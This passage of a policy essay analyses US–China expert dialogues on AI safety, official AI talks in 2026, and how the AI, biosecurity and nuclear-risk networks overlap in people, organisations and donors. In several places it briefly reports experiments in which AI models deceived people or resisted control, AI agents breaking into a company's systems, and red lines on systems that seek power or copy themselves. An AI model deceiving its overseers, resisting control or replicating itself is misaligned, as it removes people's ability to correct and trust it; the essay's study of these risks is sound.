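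The case for an epistemic community is stronger on causal beliefs. Yao, Zhang and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio and Hinton, published in *Science* in 2024. The paper explains how developers could lose control of increasingly autonomous AI systems and what companies and governments should do about it. Co-writing such a paper is much better evidence of shared beliefs than attending the same meetings. Pugwash had nothing comparable on missile defence in 1964.

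The wider field is divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed such fears. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope, and that trying to restrict access to it would do more harm than good.

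Haas's definition of an epistemic community does not require a whole discipline to agree. But a divided field makes it easier for officials to find an expert who supports what they already prefer, and the signatories can't claim to speak for AI researchers in general.

The network looks weakest on shared tests of validity. Ahmed and colleagues examine four places where the AI safety community produces knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Much of this happens outside peer review, and members both recruit newcomers and judge their ideas. The paper uses the term "epistemic community" critically, to show how the group's moral convictions have become hard to separate from its claims about the world.

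Haas's definition includes values, so strong convictions don't disqualify a community, and a claim that began on a forum may still be true. The most prominent scientists in the dialogues also made their reputations in other work. Bengio and Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before saying publicly, in 2023, that advances in AI had made them much more worried. People who change their minds when doing so casts doubt on their life's work are more convincing witnesses than people who entered the field because they were already worried.

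These replies don't fully answer the criticism, because the scientists still have to say what would prove them wrong. Their statements have improved in this respect. At Ditchley Park they warned of dangers from systems that did not yet exist, so nobody could check the warnings. In Shanghai they cited experiments in which models deceived people or resisted control, although critics can object that researchers had set up the situations artificially. The London forecast about cyberattacks can be checked in April 2027. If attackers with few resources have not acquired anything resembling a state's capabilities by then, outsiders will be able to see whether the signatories revise their view. No one in the field has come much closer to meeting Haas's retreat test.

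The signatories have a common policy aim, in that they agree on testing before release, red lines and some way of verifying compliance. They have left out several questions on which the two countries clash, such as American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Their agreement may be hardest to maintain on downloadable models, because China's leading developers release many of their models this way. A rule that delayed such releases would hurt them more than it would hurt their American rivals, who mostly keep their best models closed.

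The regular participants come closer to Haas's definition of an epistemic community than the Soviet and American scientists at Pugwash did in the 1960s. They come about as close as the ozone scientists did in the mid-1980s on causes, but not on evidence. They are a small community within a divided field. People who doubt that AI could escape human control can still accept the argument about misuse, where the experiments are more straightforward.

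### Companies and the Chinese state

Some signatories work for the companies they want governments to regulate. At Venice, these included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Jie Tang, then Zhipu's chief scientist. Critics suspect that talk of extreme risks helps large companies, since it makes their products sound powerful and could lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Such talk may also draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination.

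The statements count against the first suspicion, because a company trying to avoid regulation would not choose mandatory audits, delays before release and a legal compact. Large firms could still meet these requirements more easily than small ones, so self-interest remains possible. Industry experts also know what is technically feasible, as they did on the ozone panels. Suspicion of self-interest is weaker still because the organisers refuse money from AI laboratories and none of the four founders runs a leading AI company.

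A different concern is that the Chinese participants, because of their ties to their government, may be unable to sign anything it dislikes. Fu Ying spent her career as a diplomat, and Xue Lan has chaired a national committee of experts on AI governance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has strong state backing, and in 2024 Xi Jinping wrote Yao a public letter of praise. If the participants are constrained in this way, joint statements reflect what the government will tolerate as well as what Chinese scientists believe.

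But these ties also give the dialogues much of their value. A Chinese scientist whom Xi knows by name has the same kind of access to leaders that Evangelista found among well-placed Soviet scientists. An independent Chinese critic of the government could speak more freely at Ditchley Park but would have no way to take the argument to officials in China. The same ties make it harder to tell from a political statement whether the scientists really agree. Their technical papers are better evidence, because officials have less reason to control them.

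Western participants face a milder version of the same problem. Few of them are in a position to influence the current American administration, which has opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI. For now, the Chinese participants probably have better access to their government than the American participants have to theirs.

### What the governments have done

Officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and no second round followed. The record since then is short:

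| Date | Step | Who represented the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | One day of talks on AI in Geneva | Officials from the White House, the State Department and China's Foreign Ministry |
| November 2024 | A statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi |
| May 2026 | An agreement in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety | Presidents Trump and Xi |
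| 20 September 2026 | Talks on AI in New York, alongside trade negotiations | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Announcements of a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, after Xi's visit to Washington |
| 19 November 2026 | An understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Presidents Trump and Xi |

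The November 2024 statement is the only one of these steps that directly links AI and nuclear weapons. It is brief, and there is no way to verify compliance. But it did at least lead two nuclear-armed rivals to treat a question about AI as part of managing nuclear risk, and Trump and Xi discussed a broader version after the US presidency changed hands.

That version is known mainly from Bessent's account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said in an interview after returning from Shenzhen that the two leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". It remains unclear what counts as a major action, and whether a person who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds is "involved".

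### A dialogue run by trade officials

Trade negotiators run the current process. At the September talks, Bessent brought Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and He Lifeng brought Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator. They met in space lent by JPMorgan at its headquarters, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. In October, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the next round would be and whether senior officials would attend, and its spokeswoman referred the journalist to the department in charge.

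This arrangement has some advantages. Bessent and He meet often, have direct access to their presidents and have already reached agreements. An AI dialogue attached to their existing talks may last longer than the Geneva talks, which were not part of a wider negotiation.

It also creates a risk of what Ernst Haas called tactical linkage, because the same negotiators now handle AI, tariffs and soybeans. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI. Greer kept export controls on chips out of the September discussions, which limits the opportunities for trading safety measures against market access but also removed the subject that China most wanted to reopen.

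Trade officials would need specialists to decide what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and what to disclose. Working-level teams continued the September talks for another day, but neither government has said who took part. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, an EconoTimes article (2026), adds that public statements do not reveal who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. There is no sign so far of a formal role for scientists like the one the Montreal Protocol gives its panels.

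The next round was due in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, with the two sides sharing methods for testing models and creating a direct way to warn each other. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. Accounts of their meeting describe the understanding on military AI but no separate dialogue session. Five days later, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that it took place. The officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the round or missed the date.

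### Did the scientists influence the talks?

The order of events looks encouraging. In April 2026 the London group asked the leading AI countries to share signs of AI-driven cyberattacks. In May the two presidents agreed to new talks. By September American officials reportedly wanted to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The September agreement on incidents also resembles the request made at Ditchley Park for governments to track incidents.

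A simpler explanation is that the governments were responding to events. AI systems had become much better at finding flaws in software, and AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Any government would have wanted to discuss this, even without a statement from the Royal Society. Sharing information about threats is also routine in cybersecurity, so officials did not need AI scientists to suggest it. The hotline has a precedent in the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

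Governments also had their own motives. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The visits between nuclear laboratories had served a similar purpose, which does not require either side to accept the scientists' account of the danger.

The governments do not clearly accept it either. The London signatories described attackers without state backing as a threat to both China and the United States. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was a technological lead for American laboratories. This belief is a reason to set up an incident line, but also to keep China behind. Consensual knowledge would require both governments to agree on where the danger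 comes from.

The 2024 nuclear statement is a slightly better candidate for expert influence. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had discussed military AI and human oversight for five years, and some of its members were close to their governments. However, the United States, Britain and France had already committed themselves to human control over nuclear weapons in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to follow. It is plausible but undocumented that the experts helped Chinese officials see that they would give up little by agreeing.

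The timing of China's domestic policy also suggests that the dialogues may have had some influence. Four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system of oversight to ensure AI safety, and in September 2024 a Chinese standards body published a framework that mentioned loss of control. Yao and his colleagues probably contributed to this, since they were advising the government anyway, but it is much less clear that their dialogues with foreigners did. Chinese officials had been writing rules for algorithms and chatbots since 2021, and a scientist whom Xi listened to could have made the same case without attending the dialogues. The statement from the Shanghai dialogue cannot have caused China's premier to propose a world organisation for AI cooperation on 26 July 2025, because the dialogue had ended only the day before and a government needs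 longer than that to prepare such a proposal.

The most direct link between the unofficial and official dialogues comes from Chinese state media. An account linked to the state broadcaster spoke to core participants in Track II talks, and to people close to the Chinese negotiating team, before setting out what the November round should cover. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reposted by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists common definitions of serious risks, rules for reporting incidents and a larger role for other countries. The experts have done useful work on the first two. However, the account's consultation with experts does not show that negotiators follow their advice.

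The dialogues' influence on governments would be clearer if an official discussed one of the scientists' proposals by name, as Macmillan did with the "black boxes", or if a government put members of the scientists' network on its delegation or adopted definitions from the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary. So far none of these has happened in public.

The experts may matter more once officials turn to details. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. They write for an American institute that also works on nuclear crisis communications. In October, Brookings held a discussion of practical ways to conduct the dialogue (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Abiri suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system,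 and the London signatories already have a proposal on this. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

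## How far the AI, biosecurity and nuclear networks overlap

Very few experts belong to more than one of the AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons networks. However, the networks share several organisations and donors, and they increasingly use the same methods.

### Two measures

If *A* and *B* are two lists of people, the simplest measure of their overlap is the share of people on *A* who are also on *B*, |*A*∩*B*|/|*A*|. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of people on both lists by the number on at least one, |*A*∩*B*|/|*A*∪*B*|. It runs from 0, when the lists have nobody in common, to 1, when they are identical.

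The share of members that two groups have in common depends on which group is used as the total. All four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety work on the *International AI Safety Report*, Yoshua Bengio as chair and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers. The overlap is therefore 100% of the founders, but less than 4% of the report's contributors, who number more than 100. The Jaccard index is also below 0.04.

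### Who signed the AI statements

IDAIS, as the dialogues are known, publishes the names of the people who sign each statement. The lists from the first four meetings compare as follows:

| Earlier list | Later list | On both | Share of earlier list | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 (19 names) | Beijing, 2024 (24) | 11 | 58% | 0.34 |
| Beijing, 2024 (24) | Venice, 2024 (31) | 15 | 63% | 0.38 |
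| Venice, 2024 (31) | Shanghai, 2025 (32) | 18 | 58% | 0.40 |
| Ditchley Park, 2023 (19) | Shanghai, 2025 (32) | 9 | 47% | 0.21 |

Across the four statements, 58 people signed at least one and six signed all of them. Of the 32 signatories in Shanghai, 21 had signed before. The dialogues therefore have a stable core and a changing outer group. Mai'a Cross would count the core's repeated meetings as a sign of cohesion. The four founders also signed the fifth statement, in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At least four of the first statement's signatories, or 21%, therefore signed the fifth.

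These numbers are inexact because the sources disagree about who signed. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the same 19 names for 2023. But the participant profiles from IDAIS also list Conor McGurk, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, as a signatory in 2023 and at Beijing, and Zhang and the computer scientist Dawn Song as signatories at Venice. If the profiles are right, the share of Beijing signatories who also signed at Venice rises from 63% to 72%. A program looking for exact matches would also count one signatory as two people, because the name appears as "Zhongyuan Wang" on the Beijing list and "Wang Zhongyuan" on the Venice list.

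### Few people in more than one field

None of the 58 signatories listed a post at an organisation devoted to nuclear weapons or biosecurity. The closest was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed at Venice as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank with a large nuclear policy programme. Their careers reveal somewhat more than their posts, and at least six had a connection to one of the other fields:

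| Signatory | Connection |
|---|---|
| Fu Ying | As a Chinese diplomat, took part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme in 2003 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-directed a Stanford centre that studies nuclear weapons and biosecurity |
| Mary Robinson | Chaired the Elders, a group of former leaders that campaigns on nuclear weapons and pandemics |
| Max Tegmark | Heads the Future of Life Institute, which has paid for research on the effects of nuclear war |
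| Toby Ord | Wrote a book on threats to humanity's survival that covers all three fields |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Ran a Cambridge research centre that also studies biological and nuclear risks |

Six out of 58 is about 10%. The count may leave out people whose public biographies are incomplete, but it also uses a broad standard, because only Fu and Cuéllar had held jobs mainly concerned with international security. No signatory is known to have designed weapons or run a high-security laboratory.

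None of the AI signatories co-wrote the warning about mirror life, which has 38 authors, so both measures of overlap are zero. This isn't surprising, since one group consists mainly of computer scientists and the other of biologists. When AI scientists write about engineered pathogens, as they did in London, they therefore depend on published research or on advisers who are not on these four lists.

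The networks are also connected through a past employer, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, which Cuéllar helped to direct. Two of its other co-directors between 2007 and 2017 were David Relman, an author of the mirror life warning, and Siegfried Hecker, who had helped to start the exchanges with China's nuclear laboratories. An undated list of Pugwash council members also includes someone from the centre. These people had every chance to learn from each other, but nobody has produced a document showing that the AI dialogues or the mirror life group took an idea from Hecker's work with China.

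Pugwash has no formal membership (Pugwash), so there is no membership list from which to calculate what share signed the AI statements. The list of its council members, which is undated, could be used instead. It includes Sergio Duarte, a former head of disarmament affairs at the UN, and Alexander Dynkin, chair of the Russian Pugwash committee, neither of whom signed any of the four AI statements. The AI dialogues that Gardels likens to Pugwash resemble it in format rather than in who attends.

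Public lists of signatories probably understate the overlap with the nuclear field most, because serving officials and weapons scientists often cannot sign a public statement, even if they attend the meeting. The lists also do not show who drafted the text, refused to sign it or gave advice beforehand.

### Organisations that work on several risks

The networks overlap much more in their organisations than in their people. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published a statement on biology and AI with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), whose name reflects its origins in arms control. In July, NTI held a dialogue with Chinese experts on nuclear security. Relationships formed over nuclear weapons may have made the talks on biology easier to arrange, though neither organisation has explained how those talks came about.

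NTI and CACDA report in their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) that unofficial American and Chinese experts largely agree on the biological risks facing both countries. The two organisations ask for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and customers, technical safeguards on AI tools for biology, and standards for overseeing research that people could misuse. They also want national and international frameworks to guard against mirror life, and repeat the shared view that nobody should ever create it. This is evidence that the scientists' warning about mirror life has reached arms control specialists in China as well as biologists.

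The agreement has a gap, because NTI and CACDA concentrate on "non-state actors", such as terrorists, and do not ask for inspections of government laboratories. The United States and China can agree fairly easily that terrorists should not have biological weapons, but they would find it much harder to agree on how each could check that the other's government is not making any. That problem has weakened the Biological Weapons Convention since 1972.

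NTI also supports the AIxBio Global Forum, whose members helped develop NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which is about AI tools for engineering living things. Such a forum can give AI developers and biologists a regular place to meet.

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, tried to bring all three fields together. It invited more than 100 people from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 and AI researchers in 2017. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies are often the first to notice that a model can do something new, but specialists in weapons and conflict are needed to judge whether this creates a real danger. It therefore calls for a standing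 forum in which both groups decide which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles that came out of the meeting. The second and most concrete is that AI must not start, authorise or cause the use of nuclear weapons, and that civilian and military authorities must be able to audit any AI system that supports decisions about their use. Under the principles, governments should also deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only if these are shown to make nuclear use less likely.

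The conference's secretariat adopted the principles after listening to the participants. The participants did not sign them, so the document is weaker evidence of agreement among the three fields than a joint paper would be. However, it does argue that AI could worsen nuclear and biological risks by helping attackers break into nuclear facilities, spreading convincing falsehoods during a crisis and making biological weapons easier to develop. If governments accepted these connections, the link between AI and the older risks would be substantive.

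Nuclear experts have also attended meetings about AI. In July 2026, more than 200 people met in Castel Gandolfo and Rome for the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. Participants signed a declaration on nuclear weapons, AI and autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). APLN (2026), a network concerned with nuclear risks in Asia and the Pacific, reports that four of its members took part, including Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, and Tatsujiro Suzuki. Suzuki had represented Pugwash in a session on abolishing nuclear weapons at the Hiroshima conference eight months earlier (Pugwash (2025)).

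Suzuki's attendance, and the interest of Pugwash's chemical and biological weapons group in AI, show that people in Pugwash are taking up the subject. But Pugwash has not yet done anything on AI comparable to the trial inspections it organised for chemical weapons. In June 2026 it announced a Pugwash-Carnegie Fellow for Science and Security. The name alone does not show that the post is connected to the Carnegie Endowment, because Andrew Carnegie founded several separate organisations, which a careless count of overlaps could treat as one.

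Several other organisations with nuclear origins now work on AI or biology:

- The Federation of American Scientists, which explained the "black boxes" to the public in 1963, has held panels on AI, cyberattacks and global risk.
- The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the wartime bomb project founded, publishes on all three fields and carried the article about the Asilomar meeting.
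- The Center for Global Security Research at Livermore held a workshop on biosecurity in March 2026, according to Goldsmith (2026), who argues that the United States and China should cooperate to stop downloadable AI models from helping people make biological weapons.
- The Institute for Security and Technology in California works on emergency communications between nuclear-armed states and on the risks of AI.

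Most of this movement has been from nuclear weapons towards the newer subjects. Nuclear organisations already have contacts with governments and experience of talking to rivals. They also have a practical reason to move, because donors and officials have become more interested in AI. Few organisations founded to work on AI have developed comparable expertise on nuclear weapons. These examples cannot show what share of nuclear organisations have taken up AI, because they include only those that have.

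AI and nuclear diplomacy also overlap within the Chinese government. In May 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, co-chaired a dialogue on AI with Britain (MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026)). He had also led the Chinese side at nuclear consultations with the United States in November 2023. He could apply lessons from one set of talks to the other, including that talks can be suspended when relations worsen. However, trade officials lead the main AI talks with Washington.

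Tsinghua University connects much of the Chinese AI network. Five of the 15 China-based signatories in Shanghai listed posts there, and Fu Ying founded its Center for International Security and Strategy, which runs the dialogue on military AI with Brookings. Fu therefore belongs to both main unofficial channels. This helps ideas pass between them, but makes both depend on one university's standing with the Chinese leadership.

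### A few shared donors

Private donors pay for much of the contact between fields. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest. Berggruen also helped to organise the Venice meeting of AI scientists, and its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the statement. The institute's magazine, *Noema*, then published Gardels's comparison with Pugwash. The comparison may be fair, but Berggruen has a stake in the dialogue's reputation.

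Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has supported all three fields. In 2017 it gave about $3 million for the nuclear winter research led from Rutgers and $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which later worked on the Tianjin guidelines. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security. It has also supported NTI's biosecurity work.

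Donors sometimes sign public appeals alongside people they fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as did Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI had received Open Philanthropy grants. This is not improper, and donors presumably fund people whose views seem right to them, but the two signatures are not independent endorsements.

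A list of donors' names shows little about how much each donor matters. A Jaccard index for two fields' donors would weight the Sloan Foundation's $30,000 for dialogues on mirror life the same as Open Philanthropy's $55 million for Georgetown. A better measure would be the share of each field's money that comes from donors that also fund another field. Nobody can calculate this reliably from public records, because many donors publish only some of their grants and Chinese institutions seldom disclose how much they receive from the state.

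### Methods that crossed

American and Chinese experts have compiled glossaries on both nuclear security and AI, the clearest example of a method used in two fields. The Brookings–Tsinghua group updated the AI glossary in January 2026, according to an essay in China Focus, which describes it as more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms. The essay also says there is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the American body that sets technical standards. The nuclear experts had an easier route because the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were already preparing for a review conference where they could present their own glossary.

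AI scientists have taken more from biosecurity. The London signatories asked for mandatory screening of DNA orders two months after NTI and CACDA had done so. The company receiving an order would check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous microbe and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. An AI model may help to design a pathogen, but someone still has to obtain the physical material, and screening addresses misuse at that step. Biologists had recommended the measure for years, so the London group may not have taken it from the February statement. Its origin matters less than the fact that specialists in computing and in biology now propose the same remedy because of how the harm would come about.

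In the text published by Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院, the London group's signatories argue that a serious AI disaster could destroy public trust in AI, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear power. This argument is aimed at companies and governments that want AI to succeed. It gives them a commercial reason for caution even if they doubt that AI could escape human control.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several Chinese scientists signed it, and the Carnegie Endowment treats their participation as one step towards the founding of China's own AI safety association. The statement helped make the subject respectable, but it did not claim that reducing one of the three risks would reduce another.

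"Red lines" have also become common in more than one field. The Beijing signatories proposed them for AI systems that seek power or copy themselves, and NTI and CACDA want a similar prohibition on creating mirror organisms. The shared phrase can make the two proposals look more alike than they are, because a ban on mirror life would be easier to define. An organism either is built from mirror-image molecules or is not, whereas researchers can disagree about whether a model that ignored an instruction was seeking power.

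Verification has been the hardest method to transfer. *Plan A*, a proposal for an American deal with China on AI, would have both countries declare their computing power and pause the training of new models by 2029. Its supporters compare it to arms control. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel doubts that this will work, because China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it and has been reluctant to accept the openness that arms control requires. China seems more interested in catching up with the American nuclear arsenal than in negotiating limits while it is behind, and it may take the same view of AI.

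Checking AI models is difficult even within one country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Two American companies with similar safety concerns had less to fear from each other than two rival governments would.

AI may help verify older weapons more than arms control has so far helped verify AI. Berke and colleagues expect AI to improve the monitoring of nuclear and biological activities, for instance by helping analysts detect a civilian programme supplying a weapons project. They want humans to remain accountable for the judgement and analysts to be able to explain it. They also warn that a cheating state could learn from the monitoring model how to avoid detection, so the model's owners would have to protect it.

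### Kimmel's survey

If the fields are causally connected, officials might find it easier to begin with dangers that involve more than one of them. Kimmel tested this idea in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, shortly before the two presidents met in September 2026. Seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, rated 12 possible topics for official talks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5, separately, on feasibility, meaning the chance that governments could make real progress on it, and on its value in reducing serious risks.

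Four topics did best when Kimmel combined the two scores:

- AI that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from non-state actors
- a return to discussing AI and nuclear risk

Both groups thought cooperation on the 12 topics was valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials gave cooperation a better than even chance on only two topics. One was nuclear risk, on which Presidents Biden and Xi had already made a statement. The other was using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about almost every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

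The officials had good reasons for their pessimism. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 balloon crisis, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the American defence secretary on an emergency line. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to steal commercial secrets online for competitive advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge its intentions. People who attend unofficial dialogues have more encouraging experiences, partly because they can choose whom to meet and do not have to carry out what they agree.

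The survey is too small to measure how wide the disagreement is. With seven respondents, one person changing a score from 1 to 5 would move the group's average by almost 0.6 points, and with six, by almost 0.7. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and no Chinese officials took part. Some of the topics came from a paper led by Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the AI scientists' dialogues, so one of the networks in the survey helped to set its questions.

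The ranking is still plausible. As Kimmel points out, specialists can discuss the leading topics in technical terms, and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the planned talks aimed to stop the "proliferation" of powerful models to non-state actors. The word "proliferation" comes from nuclear policy. The governments later agreed to set up an incident channel, which supports the optimists a little, although the governments have agreed only to talk.

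### Would more overlap help?

The strongest reason for more overlap is that no single field has all the knowledge it needs. An AI company can measure whether a model answers questions about viruses better than an expert does, but it may not know which answers would remove a real obstacle for an attacker, while a biologist who does know may have no access to the model. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in its panels saw a growing shortage of "translation capacity" between AI developers and government. There was a similar mismatch between officials at the 2024 talks in Geneva, where, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts and China sent foreign policy specialists.

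People who change jobs can fill some of these gaps. A China Focus essay follows several who passed through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began at Oxford. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, Brian Tse founded Concordia AI in Beijing, and Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The essay argues that such a network can survive the loss of any one channel because its members will find another way to stay in touch.

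The same closeness can produce shared blind spots. Kimmel carried out the survey as a fellow of that centre, using topics partly drawn from a colleague of Heide's. People with similar training may ask similar questions, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One possible blind spot is the threat from states. The London signatories, NTI and CACDA, and Kimmel's respondents all give priority to non-state actors, yet only states have nuclear weapons, and the largest known biological weapons programme belonged to the Soviet government. Experts who choose subjects on which rival governments can agree may neglect what those governments could do themselves.

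Reliance on the same donors creates a financial risk. Suppose two fields have different main donors, and each donor has a 10% chance of withdrawing within five years, independently of the other. The chance that both fields lose their main donor is 1%, but it rises to 10% if they share the same one. The MacArthur Foundation, for years the nuclear field's largest private donor, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear policy. Donors who specialise in global risks have replaced some of the money, which makes the nuclear field more dependent on people who also decide what gets funded in AI safety and biosecurity.

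Disputes can spread between these networks, just as ideas do. The American ban on funding life sciences research in countries of concern grew largely out of the dispute over COVID-19. If officials apply it to China, a joint project there to test whether AI models help people handle viruses could lose its funding, although it has nothing to do with the Wuhan laboratory. The language of nonproliferation is also tied to an old grievance. Many countries without nuclear weapons think the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the privileges of those that have them, and they may say the same of rules that restrict access to powerful AI. Berke and colleagues seem aware of this, since they want to combine limits on dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce the reasons for seeking them.

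Keeping the networks apart would not fully protect them. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Climate experts had no part in the dispute, but their talks depended on the same government. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through the crisis, and China Focus attributes the dialogue's survival largely to private funding and independence from official relations. That funding also made the dialogue dependent on its donors.
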